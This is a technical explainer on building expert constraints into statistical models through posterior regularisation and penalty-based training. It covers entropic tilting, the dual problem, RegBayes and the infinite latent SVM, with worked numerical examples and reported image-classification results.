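# Posterior regularisation and penalty-based training: two ways to build expert constraints into a model

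## What does it mean to build expert knowledge into a model?

Posterior regularisation and penalty-based training are two ways to make a statistical model fit something a person already knows about its subject. Models usually learn from data alone. But a data set can be too small, or have too few labels, for a model to learn a fact that an expert could state in one sentence, so the modeller has to add that fact another way. Posterior regularisation changes the probability distribution that the modeller holds after seeing the data, whereas penalty-based training changes the rule for picking a single model.

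*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) uses part-of-speech tagging as its running example. The task is to label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on, when few or none of the words are already labelled. The model is a hidden Markov model, in which each label depends on the label before it and each word depends on its own label. The labels are latent variables, meaning that they are part of the model but are not observed. A linguist knows that a sentence should contain at least one verb and at least one noun, but the unlabelled text does not supply this fact in a usable form. Fitting the model adjusts its probabilities to make the observed words as probable as possible, and the result can capture common but irrelevant correlations, such as which words tend to follow a comma. Nothing in this process ensures that the words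 given the label intended for verbs are actually verbs.

How much such a fact helps depends on how much data there is. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer case study, compared prediction models with and without constraints drawn from clinicians' knowledge. The two kinds performed about equally well except when the training set was very small. This suggests that the larger training sets allowed several models of similar quality, in which case an expert's constraint can determine which of them to use.

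### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Write M for a model, meaning one complete setting of its parameters, and D for the data. In the tagger, the parameters are the probabilities that one label follows another and that a label produces a given word. The prior π(M) is the probability that the modeller gives to M before looking at D. The likelihood p(D|M) is the probability of the data if M were the true model. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of M after the data:

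p(M|D) = π(M) p(D|M) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) only rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are two candidate taggers, A and B, with equal prior probability, and the text is three times as probable under A as under B. The posterior probability is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A modeller who wants only one tagger can take the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the parameter value with the highest posterior probability, which here is A.

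Now suppose that A leaves 40% of sentences without a verb and B leaves 10%. This share, written ψ(M), is a constraint feature, a function that measures how far a model or a labelling has the property the expert cares about. The expectation of ψ is its probability-weighted average, which under the posterior is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.325. The linguist, allowing for headlines and captions, estimates that at most a quarter of sentences have no verb. This estimate gives an expectation constraint, an upper bound of b = 0.25 on the expectation of ψ. The posterior violates this constraint because 0.325 is greater than 0.25.

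Any repair will move the distribution away from the posterior, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(M) log [q(M) / p(M)]

The sum runs over all the models. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. If q gives each tagger probability 0.5 and p is the posterior above, KL(q‖p) is 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.144 with natural logarithms. KL(p‖q) is about 0.131, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions.

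A hard constraint must hold exactly, so a distribution with an average above 0.25 is not allowed. A soft constraint can be violated for a penalty, and the amount of violation allowed is called the slack. Even a hard constraint on an average can allow individual labellings that fall outside the limit. For example, Ganchev and colleagues require the expected number of verbs in each sentence to be at least one. If a labelling with two verbs and a labelling with none each have probability one half, the expected number is exactly one and the constraint holds.

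### The two methods in outline

Posterior regularisation restricts or penalises the distribution held after seeing the data, instead of only choosing the prior. In its simplest form, it replaces the posterior p(M|D) with q(M), the closest distribution in KL divergence that satisfies the constraint. In the example, the constraint is 0.40 q(A) + 0.10 q(B) ≤ 0.25, so A can have probability at most 0.5. The closest distribution that satisfies this gives each tagger probability 0.5, so both stay in use with new weights.

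Penalty-based training finds a single set of parameters by minimising a loss plus a weighted penalty for violating the constraint. The loss measures how badly a model fits the data and is often −log p(D|M). The user sets the penalty weight, C. Tagger A has a lower loss than tagger B, by log 3 or about 1.10, but A exceeds the linguist's bound by 0.15. Training therefore yields A if C is below about 7.3 and B if C is above it, and no value of C produces a blend of the two.

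### Where the knowledge can go in

These are two options among several. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of methods for adding knowledge to learning systems, sorts them by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the set of models under consideration, the learning algorithm, or the finished model. To compare Bayesian methods with penalties it helps to cut the middle of that list more finely. Leaving aside the data themselves (the linguist could of course sit down and label some sentences), the verb rule could go into any of these places:

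- The prior. Before seeing the text, the modeller gives more probability to parameter settings that tend to produce verbs.
- The likelihood. The modeller rebuilds the tagger so that it cannot generate a sentence without a verb. Ganchev and colleagues explain the trouble with this: at every position the model would have to keep track of whether a verb occurs anywhere else in the sentence, and that destroys the simple chain in which each label depends only on the one before.
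- The training loss. The modeller adds a cost for verbless sentences. In the same way, as the survey describes, researchers add terms for the laws of physics to the loss.
- The posterior. The modeller lets the prior and the data produce a distribution and then shifts it until the expected number of verbs is high enough.
- The outputs after training. The modeller checks the finished labellings against the rule and rejects or repairs the bad ones. The parameters stay as they were, so the same errors will keep turning up.

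One project can use more than one form of expert input. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) describes a method for learning graphs of cause and effect in which an expert answers questions. Some answers are hard constraints that rule out graphs, while others are soft constraints that enter through an informative prior, with settings that determine how many imagined observations each answer counts as.

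### Why the prior can be an awkward vehicle

Bayesian statisticians traditionally put expert knowledge in the prior, so a method that works on the posterior needs some justification. One of the two reasons Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012) give in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* is that a prior affects the posterior only indirectly, through its interaction with the likelihood. They make an exception for priors that rule out some parameter values completely, since no amount of data can bring those values back.

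Their other argument draws on a review by Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), *Statistical Methods for Eliciting Probability Distributions*. They write that experts are normally good at perceiving low-dimensional, well-behaved distributions but can be very bad at perceiving high-dimensional or skewed ones. With ten labels and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the tagger has roughly 100,000 free parameters, and a prior is a joint distribution over all of them. The linguist's knowledge is one statement about sentences. It doesn't correspond to any single parameter, and a linguist can't turn it into a distribution over 100,000 numbers by introspection.

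Research on elicitation, which turns expert judgement into probability distributions, supports the high-dimensional half of this claim quite strongly. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains that separate distributions for two quantities are not enough if the quantities are related. The expert must also judge one quantity assuming the other takes a particular value, which is noticeably harder than judging a single quantity. With three or more quantities, the expert's judgements may be inconsistent. For example, an expert might report correlations of 0.9 between X and Y, 0.9 between Y and Z, and −0.9 between X and Z, which no joint distribution can have. O'Hagan thinks that fitting a standard family of distributions becomes unreliable beyond four or five dependent quantities.

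In their review *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that many methods for several parameters at once are hard to apply beyond textbook examples. One common approach needs a covariance matrix, which has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries for d parameters, or 55 for ten parameters and 5,050 for a hundred. Moala and O'Hagan developed a more flexible method because experts find it difficult to specify variances and correlations, but Mikkola and colleagues note that its empirical demonstration covered only two parameters. Neural networks are the extreme case because they can have millions of parameters, with no interpretation an expert could use.

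The claim that experts do well in low dimensions has weaker support. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses for the probability that the number of Muslims recorded in the 2011 census of England and Wales exceeded 8 million, and the probability that it exceeded 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher average probabilities for both questions, apparently because the first number served as an anchor. O'Hagan says they weren't a proper random sample, but the same pattern appeared in all ten courses, with a single inversion in one. O'Hagan also cites studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing quantities with surprising values. Still, "good" seems generous for unaided experts, even with one quantity.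 Careful protocols exist to reduce these biases, but they take a lot of the experts' time.

Priors can still be useful when elicitation is hard. An analyst can sometimes recast the question so that the parts are independent. Mikkola and colleagues give the example of two drugs, where an expert can judge the effect of one and then, separately, how much more or less effective the other is. An analyst can also ask about things the expert could observe and work back to the parameters, which is closer to how the linguist thinks, but almost every method for doing this works only for a specific kind of model. Experts can also sometimes judge dependence directly. Mikkola and colleagues report two experiments, comparing six ways of eliciting dependence, in which asking the expert for a correlation was a reasonable approach.

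Posterior regularisation is attractive because it lets the expert state a rule in terms she already uses, such as a bound on verbs per sentence, instead of describing a joint distribution over parameters. She must still supply the bound, however, and it applies to an average. Mikkola and colleagues cite strong evidence that when a quantity is highly skewed, people's estimates of its mean drift towards its median. This bias could distort a bound on the average cost of an insurance claim, where a few huge claims dominate, but it doesn't affect "at least one verb", because grammar fixes that number.

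The idea of constraining the posterior distribution developed over about fifteen years. In *Maximum entropy discrimination* (1999), Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara trained classifiers by finding a distribution over parameters instead of a single setting. They kept this distribution as close as possible to a prior while requiring it to classify the training examples correctly, by a margin, on average. In *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints* (2007), Graça, Ganchev and Taskar applied expectation constraints to latent labels during training. Ganchev and colleagues developed this into a framework they called posterior regularisation in 2010. Zhu and colleagues then extended the approach to full Bayesian inference, where the constrained distribution ranges over the models themselves. They published the final version of this method, regularised Bayesian inference (RegBayes), in 2014.

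## How does posterior regularisation change a Bayesian posterior?

Simple arithmetic was enough to find the closest distribution that met the linguist's bound because there were only two taggers. With three or more models, many distributions can lie exactly on the bound, so the modeller needs a general method for finding the closest one. Zhu and colleagues provide such a method by rewriting Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem, to which an expert's constraint can be added fairly naturally.

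Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each with prior probability 1/3, and it lands heads three times in four flips. The probability of that result under the three values is 0.0256, 0.25 and 0.4096, respectively, so Bayes' rule gives them posterior probabilities of about 0.037, 0.365 and 0.598. The posterior mean is 0.668, which is also the predicted probability that the next flip lands heads. An expert who has examined the coin then says that the next flip is no more likely to land heads than tails, so the mean must be at most 0.5.

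### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

Take any distribution q(M) over the models and give it a score, where lower is better:

F(q) = KL(q‖π) − Σ q(M) log p(D|M)

The first term measures how far q is from the prior. The second is the expected log-likelihood, which is high when q gives high probability to models that fit the data. The 2024 paper *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* considers each term alone. Minimising only the divergence returns the prior, so the modeller learns nothing. Maximising only the expected log-likelihood puts all the probability on the best-fitting model, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The two terms together have a single minimum, the Bayesian posterior.

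In the coin example, the prior scores 1.981 and a distribution that puts all its probability on 0.8 scores 1.991. The posterior scores 1.477, which is lower than any other distribution.

The proof is short. Combining the logarithms gives

F(q) = Σ q(M) log [q(M) / (π(M) p(D|M))]

By Bayes' rule, π(M) p(D|M) is the same as p(M|D) p(D), so

F(q) = KL(q‖p(M|D)) − log p(D)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q is the posterior, so the posterior has the lowest score. That score is −log p(D), which is 1.477 for the coin.

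This result is much older than RegBayes, though papers credit different people for it. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) traces it at least to Csiszár and to Donsker and Varadhan, both in 1975. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) cites Zellner (1988), and *A Generalization of Amari's Bayesian Duality* (2026) credits Jaynes with formalising the link to Bayes' rule, starting from work on maximum entropy in 1957.

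Solving the optimisation problem is exactly as hard as computing the posterior, but writing Bayes' rule this way lets a modeller change the problem in two useful ways. The modeller can search only among simpler distributions, such as Gaussians, which gives the approximations that *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) describes. The modeller can also add constraints on the posterior, an option that the survey *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) singles out.

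### Adding the expert's constraint

RegBayes keeps the score F(q) and adds a cost for breaking the expert's rules. Write E_q[ψ] for the average of ψ under q. With several constraints, numbered by t, the problem is:

minimise KL(q‖π) − E_q[log p(D|M)] + U(ξ) over q and ξ, subject to E_q[ψ_t] ≤ b_t + ξ_t for every t

Each ξ_t is the slack on one constraint, and U is the penalty on that slack. The first two terms equal KL(q‖p(M|D)) up to a constant, so the optimal q balances closeness to the ordinary posterior against the penalty for violating the constraints.

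The choice of U determines whether the constraints are hard or soft. For a hard constraint, U is zero when the slack is zero and infinite otherwise. For a soft constraint, a common choice is C times the total slack, where the slack cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues describe a hard constraint as one region of permitted distributions and a soft constraint as a family of regions, each with its own penalty.

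Their formulation is more general than the coin example requires. A feature ψ can depend on the data as well as the model, and the penalty can be any convex function of the averages, subject to a mild continuity condition. For instance, an expert might estimate the proportions of several categories, and the modeller could penalise the KL divergence between those estimates and the proportions under q. It is often convenient to eliminate the slack by writing g(E_q[ψ]) for the lowest penalty at which the constraints permit the averages E_q[ψ].

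The permitted set of distributions is convex. If two distributions both have a mean of at most 0.5, so does any mixture of them, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the two means. The KL divergence is also strictly convex in q, so the problem has at most one solution, and any local minimum is the global minimum.

For the coin, the expert's rule permits any distribution in which 0.8 is no more probable than 0.2, including some odd ones. Putting all the probability on 0.5 satisfies the rule, with a KL divergence of 1.01 from the posterior. Splitting the probability equally between 0.2 and 0.8 also satisfies it, with a divergence of 1.21. So does ignoring the flips and going back to the prior, with a divergence of 0.50.

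### The tilted posterior

Forecasters use the same construction under the name entropic tilting, usually on a predictive distribution for future quantities. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, give a direct derivation for a finite set of possibilities. Write p_i for the posterior probability of model i, q_i for its new probability and ψ_i for its feature value. To handle a constraint that binds, add it to the divergence with a multiplier λ:

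Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i) + λ(Σ q_i ψ_i − b)

Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives log(q_i/p_i) = −λψ_i + constant, where the constant is the same for every model and makes the probabilities sum to one. Hence

q_i = p_i exp(−λψ_i) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ p_i exp(−λψ_i)

The second derivative is 1/q_i, which is positive, so this is a minimum. The operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each posterior probability by a factor that shrinks as ψ grows, then rescales the results.

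Theorem 6 of Zhu and colleagues, their representation theorem, extends this to infinite sets of models, several constraints at once and any of the convex costs above:

q(M) = p(M|D) exp(−Σ λ_t ψ_t(M)) / Z(λ)

(They write the exponent with a plus sign, so their multipliers are the negatives of these.) The regularised posterior is the ordinary posterior multiplied by one extra factor. The expert chooses the features in that factor, and the optimisation determines how strongly each one counts.

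For the coin, ψ is simply the heads-probability. At a mean of exactly 0.5, the values 0.2 and 0.8 must have equal probability. The data make 0.8 sixteen times as probable as 0.2, so the tilt has to cancel a factor of 16 over a gap of 0.6:

exp(0.6λ) = 16, so λ = ln 16 / 0.6 ≈ 4.62

Each step of 0.3 up the scale therefore divides the weight by another factor of 4. Tilting changes the weights from 0.0256, 0.25 and 0.4096 to 0.0256, 0.0625 and 0.0256. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives q ≈ 0.225, 0.550 and 0.225. The KL divergence of q from the original posterior is about 0.41.

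The value 0.8 keeps 22.5% of the probability, although the expert's statement might seem to exclude it, because the constraint is on the average and 0.2 balances 0.8. The tilt raises the probability of 0.2 about sixfold, from 3.7% to 22.5%, though the flips gave little reason to believe in such a coin. An expert who means that no value above 0.5 is possible should choose another feature, equal to 1 for values above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, with a bound of zero. This has the same effect as truncating the prior, and gives probabilities of 0.093, 0.907 and 0. Because the two readings of "at most 0.5" lead to quite different posteriors, the modeller has to ask which one the expert intends.

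The expert's rule moves the answer nearly as far from the posterior as discarding the data would, with a divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.50 for returning to the prior. Four flips are weak evidence, but a divergence this large should prompt the modeller to ask whether the data and the expert are describing the same coin.

### Finding the multiplier through the dual problem

Symmetry gave away the multiplier for the coin. Usually the modeller has to find λ by solving a second optimisation problem, the dual, in which the multipliers are the unknowns. Let p stand for the posterior and q_λ for the posterior tilted by λ. For any q and any λ ≥ 0, the definitions give

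KL(q‖p) + λ(E_q[ψ] − b) = KL(q‖q_λ) − log Z(λ) − λb

If q satisfies the constraint, the term multiplied by λ is zero or negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least as large as the left-hand side. On the right, KL(q‖q_λ) is never negative. Therefore every permitted q satisfies

KL(q‖p) ≥ −log Z(λ) − λb

Any choice of λ thus gives a lower bound on how far a distribution must be from the posterior to satisfy the expert's constraint. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the largest lower bound. If the tilted distribution meets the constraint with equality, its distance from the posterior equals the lower bound, so no distribution that satisfies the constraint can be closer.

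| λ | q(0.2) | q(0.5) | q(0.8) | Mean | Guaranteed minimum KL cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.365 | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.479 | 0.431 | 0.602 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.545 | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.402 |
| 4.62 | 0.225 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 6 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.143 | 0.445 | 0.372 |

The guarantee peaks at λ = 4.62, where the mean reaches the bound. At larger λ, the tilt lowers the mean further than the expert required.

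The mean falls steadily as λ rises, both for the coin and in general. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which solves the same kind of problem to study image models, shows that the feature's average changes at a rate equal to its variance under the tilted distribution. With the sign convention here, it falls at that rate. So if the feature varies at all, each achievable bound corresponds to one λ, which a standard root-finding method can find. For the coin, Newton's method starting from zero gives 5.82 and then 4.60, which is already close to the solution.

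The dual is also much smaller than the original problem because it has one unknown per constraint, however many models there are. In the tagging example, q is a distribution over roughly 100,000 parameters, but the linguist's single rule adds one λ. Chamon, Karimi and Korba (2024), in *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo*, point out that the dual is concave whatever the features are, so it too has no false peaks.

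The multiplier is the rate at which the minimum KL divergence falls as the bound loosens. Relaxing the expert's bound from 0.50 to 0.51 would reduce the minimum divergence by about 0.046. If the multiplier is zero, as when the posterior already satisfies the constraint, loosening the bound would not reduce it.

Chamon and colleagues use this to interpret a fairness constraint. They fitted a Bayesian model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without constraints, its average predicted probability was 26.2% for men and 5% for women. They then required the average for each sex to be no more than one percentage point below the average for everyone. The averages became 18.1% for men and 15.1% for women, and accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. The multiplier was zero for the men's constraint and about 160 for the women's, so only the women's constraint affected the posterior.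 With a multiplier that large, even a slightly looser tolerance should change the result noticeably, and a second run with a tolerance of three points confirmed this.

However, the reported averages suggest that the solution was not exact. The overall average without the constraint was 19.1%, which implies that about two thirds of the people were men. The overall average with the constraint must then be about 17.1%, so the women's average was still two points below it instead of one. Approximate sampling or a mismatch between training and test data could explain the difference.

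Zero multipliers also matter when constraints overlap. When the posterior violates a single bound, the closest permitted distribution always lies exactly on that bound. This does not always extend to several bounds, although Tallman and West write that hitting all of them exactly is optimal if the starting distribution falls short of each one. Suppose two quantities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their means are required to be at least 1 and at least 0.1. Hitting both bounds exactly gives a KL divergence of about 2.18. Constraining only the first mean to equal 1 raises the second to 0.9 through the correlation, which satisfies both requirements with a KL divergence of only 0.5. The correct dual keeps the multipliers for such one-sided bounds from changing sign, and gives the second constraint a multiplier of zero.

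### When the dual has a solution

The duality argument can fail in a few ways, and the coin example shows two of them. Suppose the expert requires a mean of at most 0.1. No mixture of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a mean that low, so no distribution satisfies the constraint, and the dual objective grows without limit as λ increases.

A demand for at most 0.2 is a borderline case, because the only distribution that qualifies puts all the probability on 0.2. Its KL divergence is finite, at about 3.29. But an exponential factor is never zero for a finite λ, so no finite tilt can remove the other two values. The dual approaches 3.29 as λ goes to infinity but never reaches it. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, prove that, for a finite set of possibilities, the tilted distributions still converge to the correct one if the sequence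 of multipliers brings the dual towards its best value.

Neither case can occur if some distribution at a finite KL divergence from the posterior strictly satisfies every upper bound. Chamon and colleagues prove that finite optimal multipliers then exist, that the dual and the original problem have the same value, and that the solution is the tilted posterior. For the coin, any bound above 0.2 meets this condition. Zhu and colleagues give more general conditions but say these can be difficult to check in practice. Following Altun and Smola (2006), they suggest solving the dual and checking whether the multipliers go to infinity.

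Heavy tails cause a separate problem because the tilted distribution exists only if Z(λ) is finite, a requirement that *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) states in its version of the result. The standard counterexample, which Tallman and West also use, is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If a modeller tries to set its mean to a chosen value, no closest distribution exists, because moving a tiny amount of probability very far out can change the mean by any amount, and moving less probability even further out makes the same change but keeps the distribution closer to the original. Features with a limited range avoid this problem. The linguist's constraint uses such a feature, since the share of sentences without a verb is always between 0 and 1.

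### Hard and soft constraints in the dual

The form of the tilted posterior is the same for hard and soft constraints. What changes is the dual, and therefore the size of λ. For a general cost g, the dual is to maximise

−log Z(λ) − g*(λ)

where g*(λ) is the largest value of λu − g(u) over all possible averages u. Mathematicians call g* the convex conjugate of g. For a hard upper bound it equals λb when λ is zero or positive and infinity when λ is negative, which gives back the dual above. Dudík and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues work out other cases, which translate into the notation used here as follows:

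| Requirement on the average of ψ | Term g*(λ) in the dual | Effect on λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly b | λb | Can have either sign |
| At most b | λb | Zero or positive |
| Within β of b | λb + β\|λ\| | Shrinks towards zero, often to exactly zero |
| At most b, with each unit of excess costing C | λb | Between 0 and C |
| Any deviation from b costs its square divided by 2α | λb + αλ²/2 | Shrinks smoothly towards zero |

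With a linear penalty on the slack, the multiplier λ can never exceed C. If meeting the bound exactly would need a larger multiplier, λ stops at C and the average stays above b. The soft version also has a solution when the expert's demand is impossible to meet. If the expert requires a mean of at most 0.1 for the coin, the hard constraint has no solution, but the soft version tilts the posterior as far as C allows.

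A tolerance band makes sense when b is an estimate. Dudík and colleagues were estimating where bird species live from records of sightings, so their target averages came from samples. A sample average will almost never equal the true one, and forcing the model to match it exactly makes the model fit noise. In their experiments, they used wider bands for less certain sample averages. An expert's guess that "about a quarter" of sentences have no verb is also uncertain, but there is no sampling error from which to calculate the band's width, so a modeller would have to ask the expert how wide it should be.

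The absolute-value term in the dual has the same form as the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the squared term has the same form as the ridge penalty. With many expert rules, a tolerance band will therefore tend to make inactive the rules that the posterior already roughly satisfies, leaving only a few active.

### Why exact solutions are rare

The tilted formula can be hard to compute because Z(λ) is a sum over every model. With 100 yes-or-no parameters, the sum has about 10^30 terms, and a search for λ needs a new sum for every value it tries. The posterior often requires approximation even without a constraint.

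In some cases, the tilted posterior stays in the same family as the original, so it is easy to simulate. For example, if the posterior for a quantity θ is normal with mean m and variance v, tilting it by exp(−λθ) gives another normal distribution with mean m − λv and the same variance. To bring the mean down to b, the modeller sets λ to (m − b)/v. *Bayesian Benchmarking Small Area Estimation via Entropic Tilting* (2024) uses models that also have this property to adjust estimates for many small areas so that their weighted total matches a fixed benchmark.

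If the modeller can at least draw samples from the ordinary posterior, they can reweight those samples. In the method Tallman and West describe, each sample gets a weight proportional to exp(−λψ), with λ chosen so that the weighted average meets the constraint. The weakness is that a few samples may get most of the weight. Among 1,000 samples from the coin's posterior, about 37 would have the value 0.2, and those 37 would have to represent 22.5% of the new distribution. The usual formula gives an effective sample size of about 440. That is tolerable for a coin, but in a large model with a constraint far from the posterior, there may be hardly any samples in the region that matters.

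An alternative is to sample from the tilted distribution directly while adjusting λ. Zhu and colleagues mention this strategy only briefly and refer to Schofield's 2006 thesis, *Fitting maximum-entropy models on large sample spaces*, which covers Monte Carlo methods for cases where exact computation isn't practical. Chamon and colleagues give a more recent version. At each step, their algorithm moves a single sample towards regions of higher tilted probability, with some random noise. It then raises λ if the sample exceeds the bound and lowers λ if the sample is below it, but never below zero. Chamon and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges under convexity conditions on the target distribution and the constraints, and give guarantees for a slower variant that handles some non-convex features.

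One test used this method to confine a standard normal distribution to the interval from 1 to 3. The estimated mean was 1.508, closer to the true value of 1.510 than the estimates from two competing samplers, 1.488 and 1.470. But 2% of the samples still fell outside the interval, so a finite run can slightly violate a constraint that is hard in theory.

Zhu and colleagues use a mean-field approximation for their own models, which assumes that q is a product of independent factors, one for each group of variables. The algorithm updates one factor at a time while holding the others fixed, solves for the multipliers together with the factor they affect most directly, and repeats until the solution converges.

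The factorisation destroys the convexity that made the original problem well behaved. Consider two words that must share a label. A distribution in which both are certainly nouns factorises, and so does one in which both are certainly verbs. An equal mixture of the two doesn't, because knowing one label reveals the other. The set of permitted distributions is therefore not convex, since a convex set contains every mixture of its members. Each update may still be a convex problem, but the full procedure can stop at a local optimum that depends on where it started. Zhu and colleagues report averages over five random starts for their mean-field results.

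The approximation also affects whether the expert's constraint holds. The algorithm chooses λ so that the average of ψ under the factorised q satisfies the bound, within any slack the modeller allows. If q is a poor match for the exact tilted posterior at that λ, the exact average could violate the bound. A modeller who can draw even a modest number of accurate samples from the tilted posterior can check this by averaging ψ over them.

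## What did Zhu and colleagues build with it, and did it help?

Zhu and colleagues used RegBayes to build classifiers, so their constraints came from labelled examples rather than from an expert. Their models learn hidden features of the data, and each training label pushes the model towards features that help predict that label. In experiments published in 2014, learning the features and the classifier together usually worked better than learning the features first and the classifier afterwards.

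### From a margin to a posterior constraint

Suppose a model M gives each example x a score f(x; M) and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score times the true label y. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the prediction is more clearly right. Training a support vector machine (SVM) means searching for one set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, with a penalty for shortfalls.

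In maximum entropy discrimination, the margin requirement applies to the average score of all the models, and the sign of that average is the prediction. Jaakkola and colleagues handled shortfalls through a prior on the margins, whereas Zhu and colleagues use slack. For two labels, the constraint on example n is

y_n E_q[f(x_n; M)] ≥ 1 − ξ_n, with ξ_n ≥ 0

This is an ordinary expectation constraint, with feature ψ_n = −y_n f(x_n; M) and bound −1. If each unit of slack costs C, the cheapest slack that satisfies it is max(0, 1 − y_n E_q[f(x_n; M)]), which is the hinge loss that SVMs use. The whole problem is then to minimise

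KL(q‖p(M|D)) + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_n E_q[f(x_n; M)])

For example, if two equally probable models give an image labelled +1 scores of 2 and −0.4, the average is 0.8. The prediction is right but falls 0.2 short of the margin, which adds a penalty of 0.2C. With more than two labels, the true label's average score must exceed every other label's by a set amount.

The solution is the tilted posterior of Theorem 6, with one multiplier for each two-label example. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that only a few multipliers are non-zero, because most constraints hold automatically once the difficult examples satisfy theirs. They also show that, with a linear score and a standard normal prior on the weights, their dual problem differs from an SVM's by a single term, which comes from their different penalty for shortfalls. *Feature Selection and Dualities in Maximum Entropy Discrimination* (Jebara,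 2000) extended the method to selecting input features.

Zhu, Ahmed and Xing (2009) brought hidden features into this scheme with *MedLDA*, which builds on a topic model. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. If trained on words alone, it may find topics that have little to do with the user's question, such as separating comedies from thrillers when the user wants to predict ratings from film reviews. MedLDA adds margin constraints so that the topics must also predict the label or rating. It did better than likelihood-based topic models on film reviews and newsgroup posts, but the user still had to choose the number of topics.

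### The infinite latent SVM

The infinite latent SVM removes that choice. Each image has a list of hidden features that are either on or off. Each active feature adds its own pattern to the image's measurements, and the classifier gives each feature a weight for each label. The features have to both explain the images and separate the classes. The likelihood covers only the images, so the labels affect the model only through the constraints. Without the constraints, the classifier weights would stay at their prior.

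The prior on the features is an Indian buffet process, which allows an unlimited number of features but makes each successive one less likely to be active. It draws a number between 0 and 1 for each feature and multiplies it by all the earlier ones to get the probability that the feature is active. A parameter α sets the expected number of active features per image. Across N images, the expected number of features in use is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). With α = 3, that is about 16 features for 100 images and 22 for 1,000, so the number of features grows slowly with the data.

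For their mean-field approximation, Zhu and colleagues set an upper limit on the number of features, 300 in the image experiments. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Infer the features with the classifier fixed. Whether a feature is likely to be on depends on the prior, on how well it helps to explain the image, and on a term from the margin constraint. Suppose the prior and the image leave a feature at 50%, one wrong label has a multiplier of 1, and the feature's weight for the true label is 1.5 higher than for that wrong label. The probability rises to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%.
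2. Fit the classifier with the features fixed. The posterior over the weights is a normal distribution, and an ordinary SVM solver finds its mean from the average feature values. The solver also returns the multipliers for the next round of step 1.

Test images have no labels, so the algorithm infers their features without the margin term. It processes them alongside the training images, so they also influence the patterns the model learns. Zhu and colleagues found that inferring test features separately after training made little difference to performance.

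The multi-task version handles several related prediction problems at once. Each hidden feature is a sum of input measurements selected by a binary matrix that all the tasks share, and each task has its own weights on these features. The Indian buffet process is here the prior for the matrix, so the number of shared features does not need to be set in advance.

### The image experiments

The image tests used TRECVID2003, which has 1,078 video frames in five categories, such as basketball scenes and weather news, and a Flickr set of 3,411 photographs of 13 kinds of animal. The four methods nearly form a two-by-two design. Two have a fixed number of features and two have an unlimited number, and within each pair one method learns the features and the classifier jointly while the other learns them in two stages. Zhu and colleagues reported results for the fixed-size models at the number of features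 that worked best.

| Data set and measure | Fixed, two-stage | Fixed, joint | Unlimited, two-stage | Unlimited, joint (infinite latent SVM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRECVID2003, accuracy | 0.565 | 0.566 | 0.553 | 0.563 |
| TRECVID2003, F1 | 0.427 | 0.430 | 0.397 | 0.448 |
| Flickr, accuracy | 0.476 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| Flickr, F1 | 0.461 | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.510 |

F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of the class's true members that it finds. The table gives F1 averaged over classes.

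Joint learning clearly helped on Flickr, where it raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points with unlimited features and 6.2 with a fixed number. On TRECVID2003 it made little difference to accuracy. Zhu and colleagues write that the infinite latent SVM is "much better" than both two-stage methods, but the fixed-size two-stage method was slightly more accurate on TRECVID2003, at 0.565 against 0.563. Even if all 1,078 frames had been test images, an accuracy near 0.56 would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these accuracies are too close to rank the methods reliably. The infinite model did have the best F1 on TRECVID2003.

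The unlimited prior didn't improve accuracy over the tuned joint model, but it removed the need to search for the right number of features (40 for the fixed-size joint model on Flickr). The number still depends on how the algorithm is initialised as well as on the data. Zhu and colleagues note that some features on Flickr hardly varied between classes because every feature started out about 50% likely to be on. Starting later features at lower probabilities left many of them inactive.

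### The multi-task experiments

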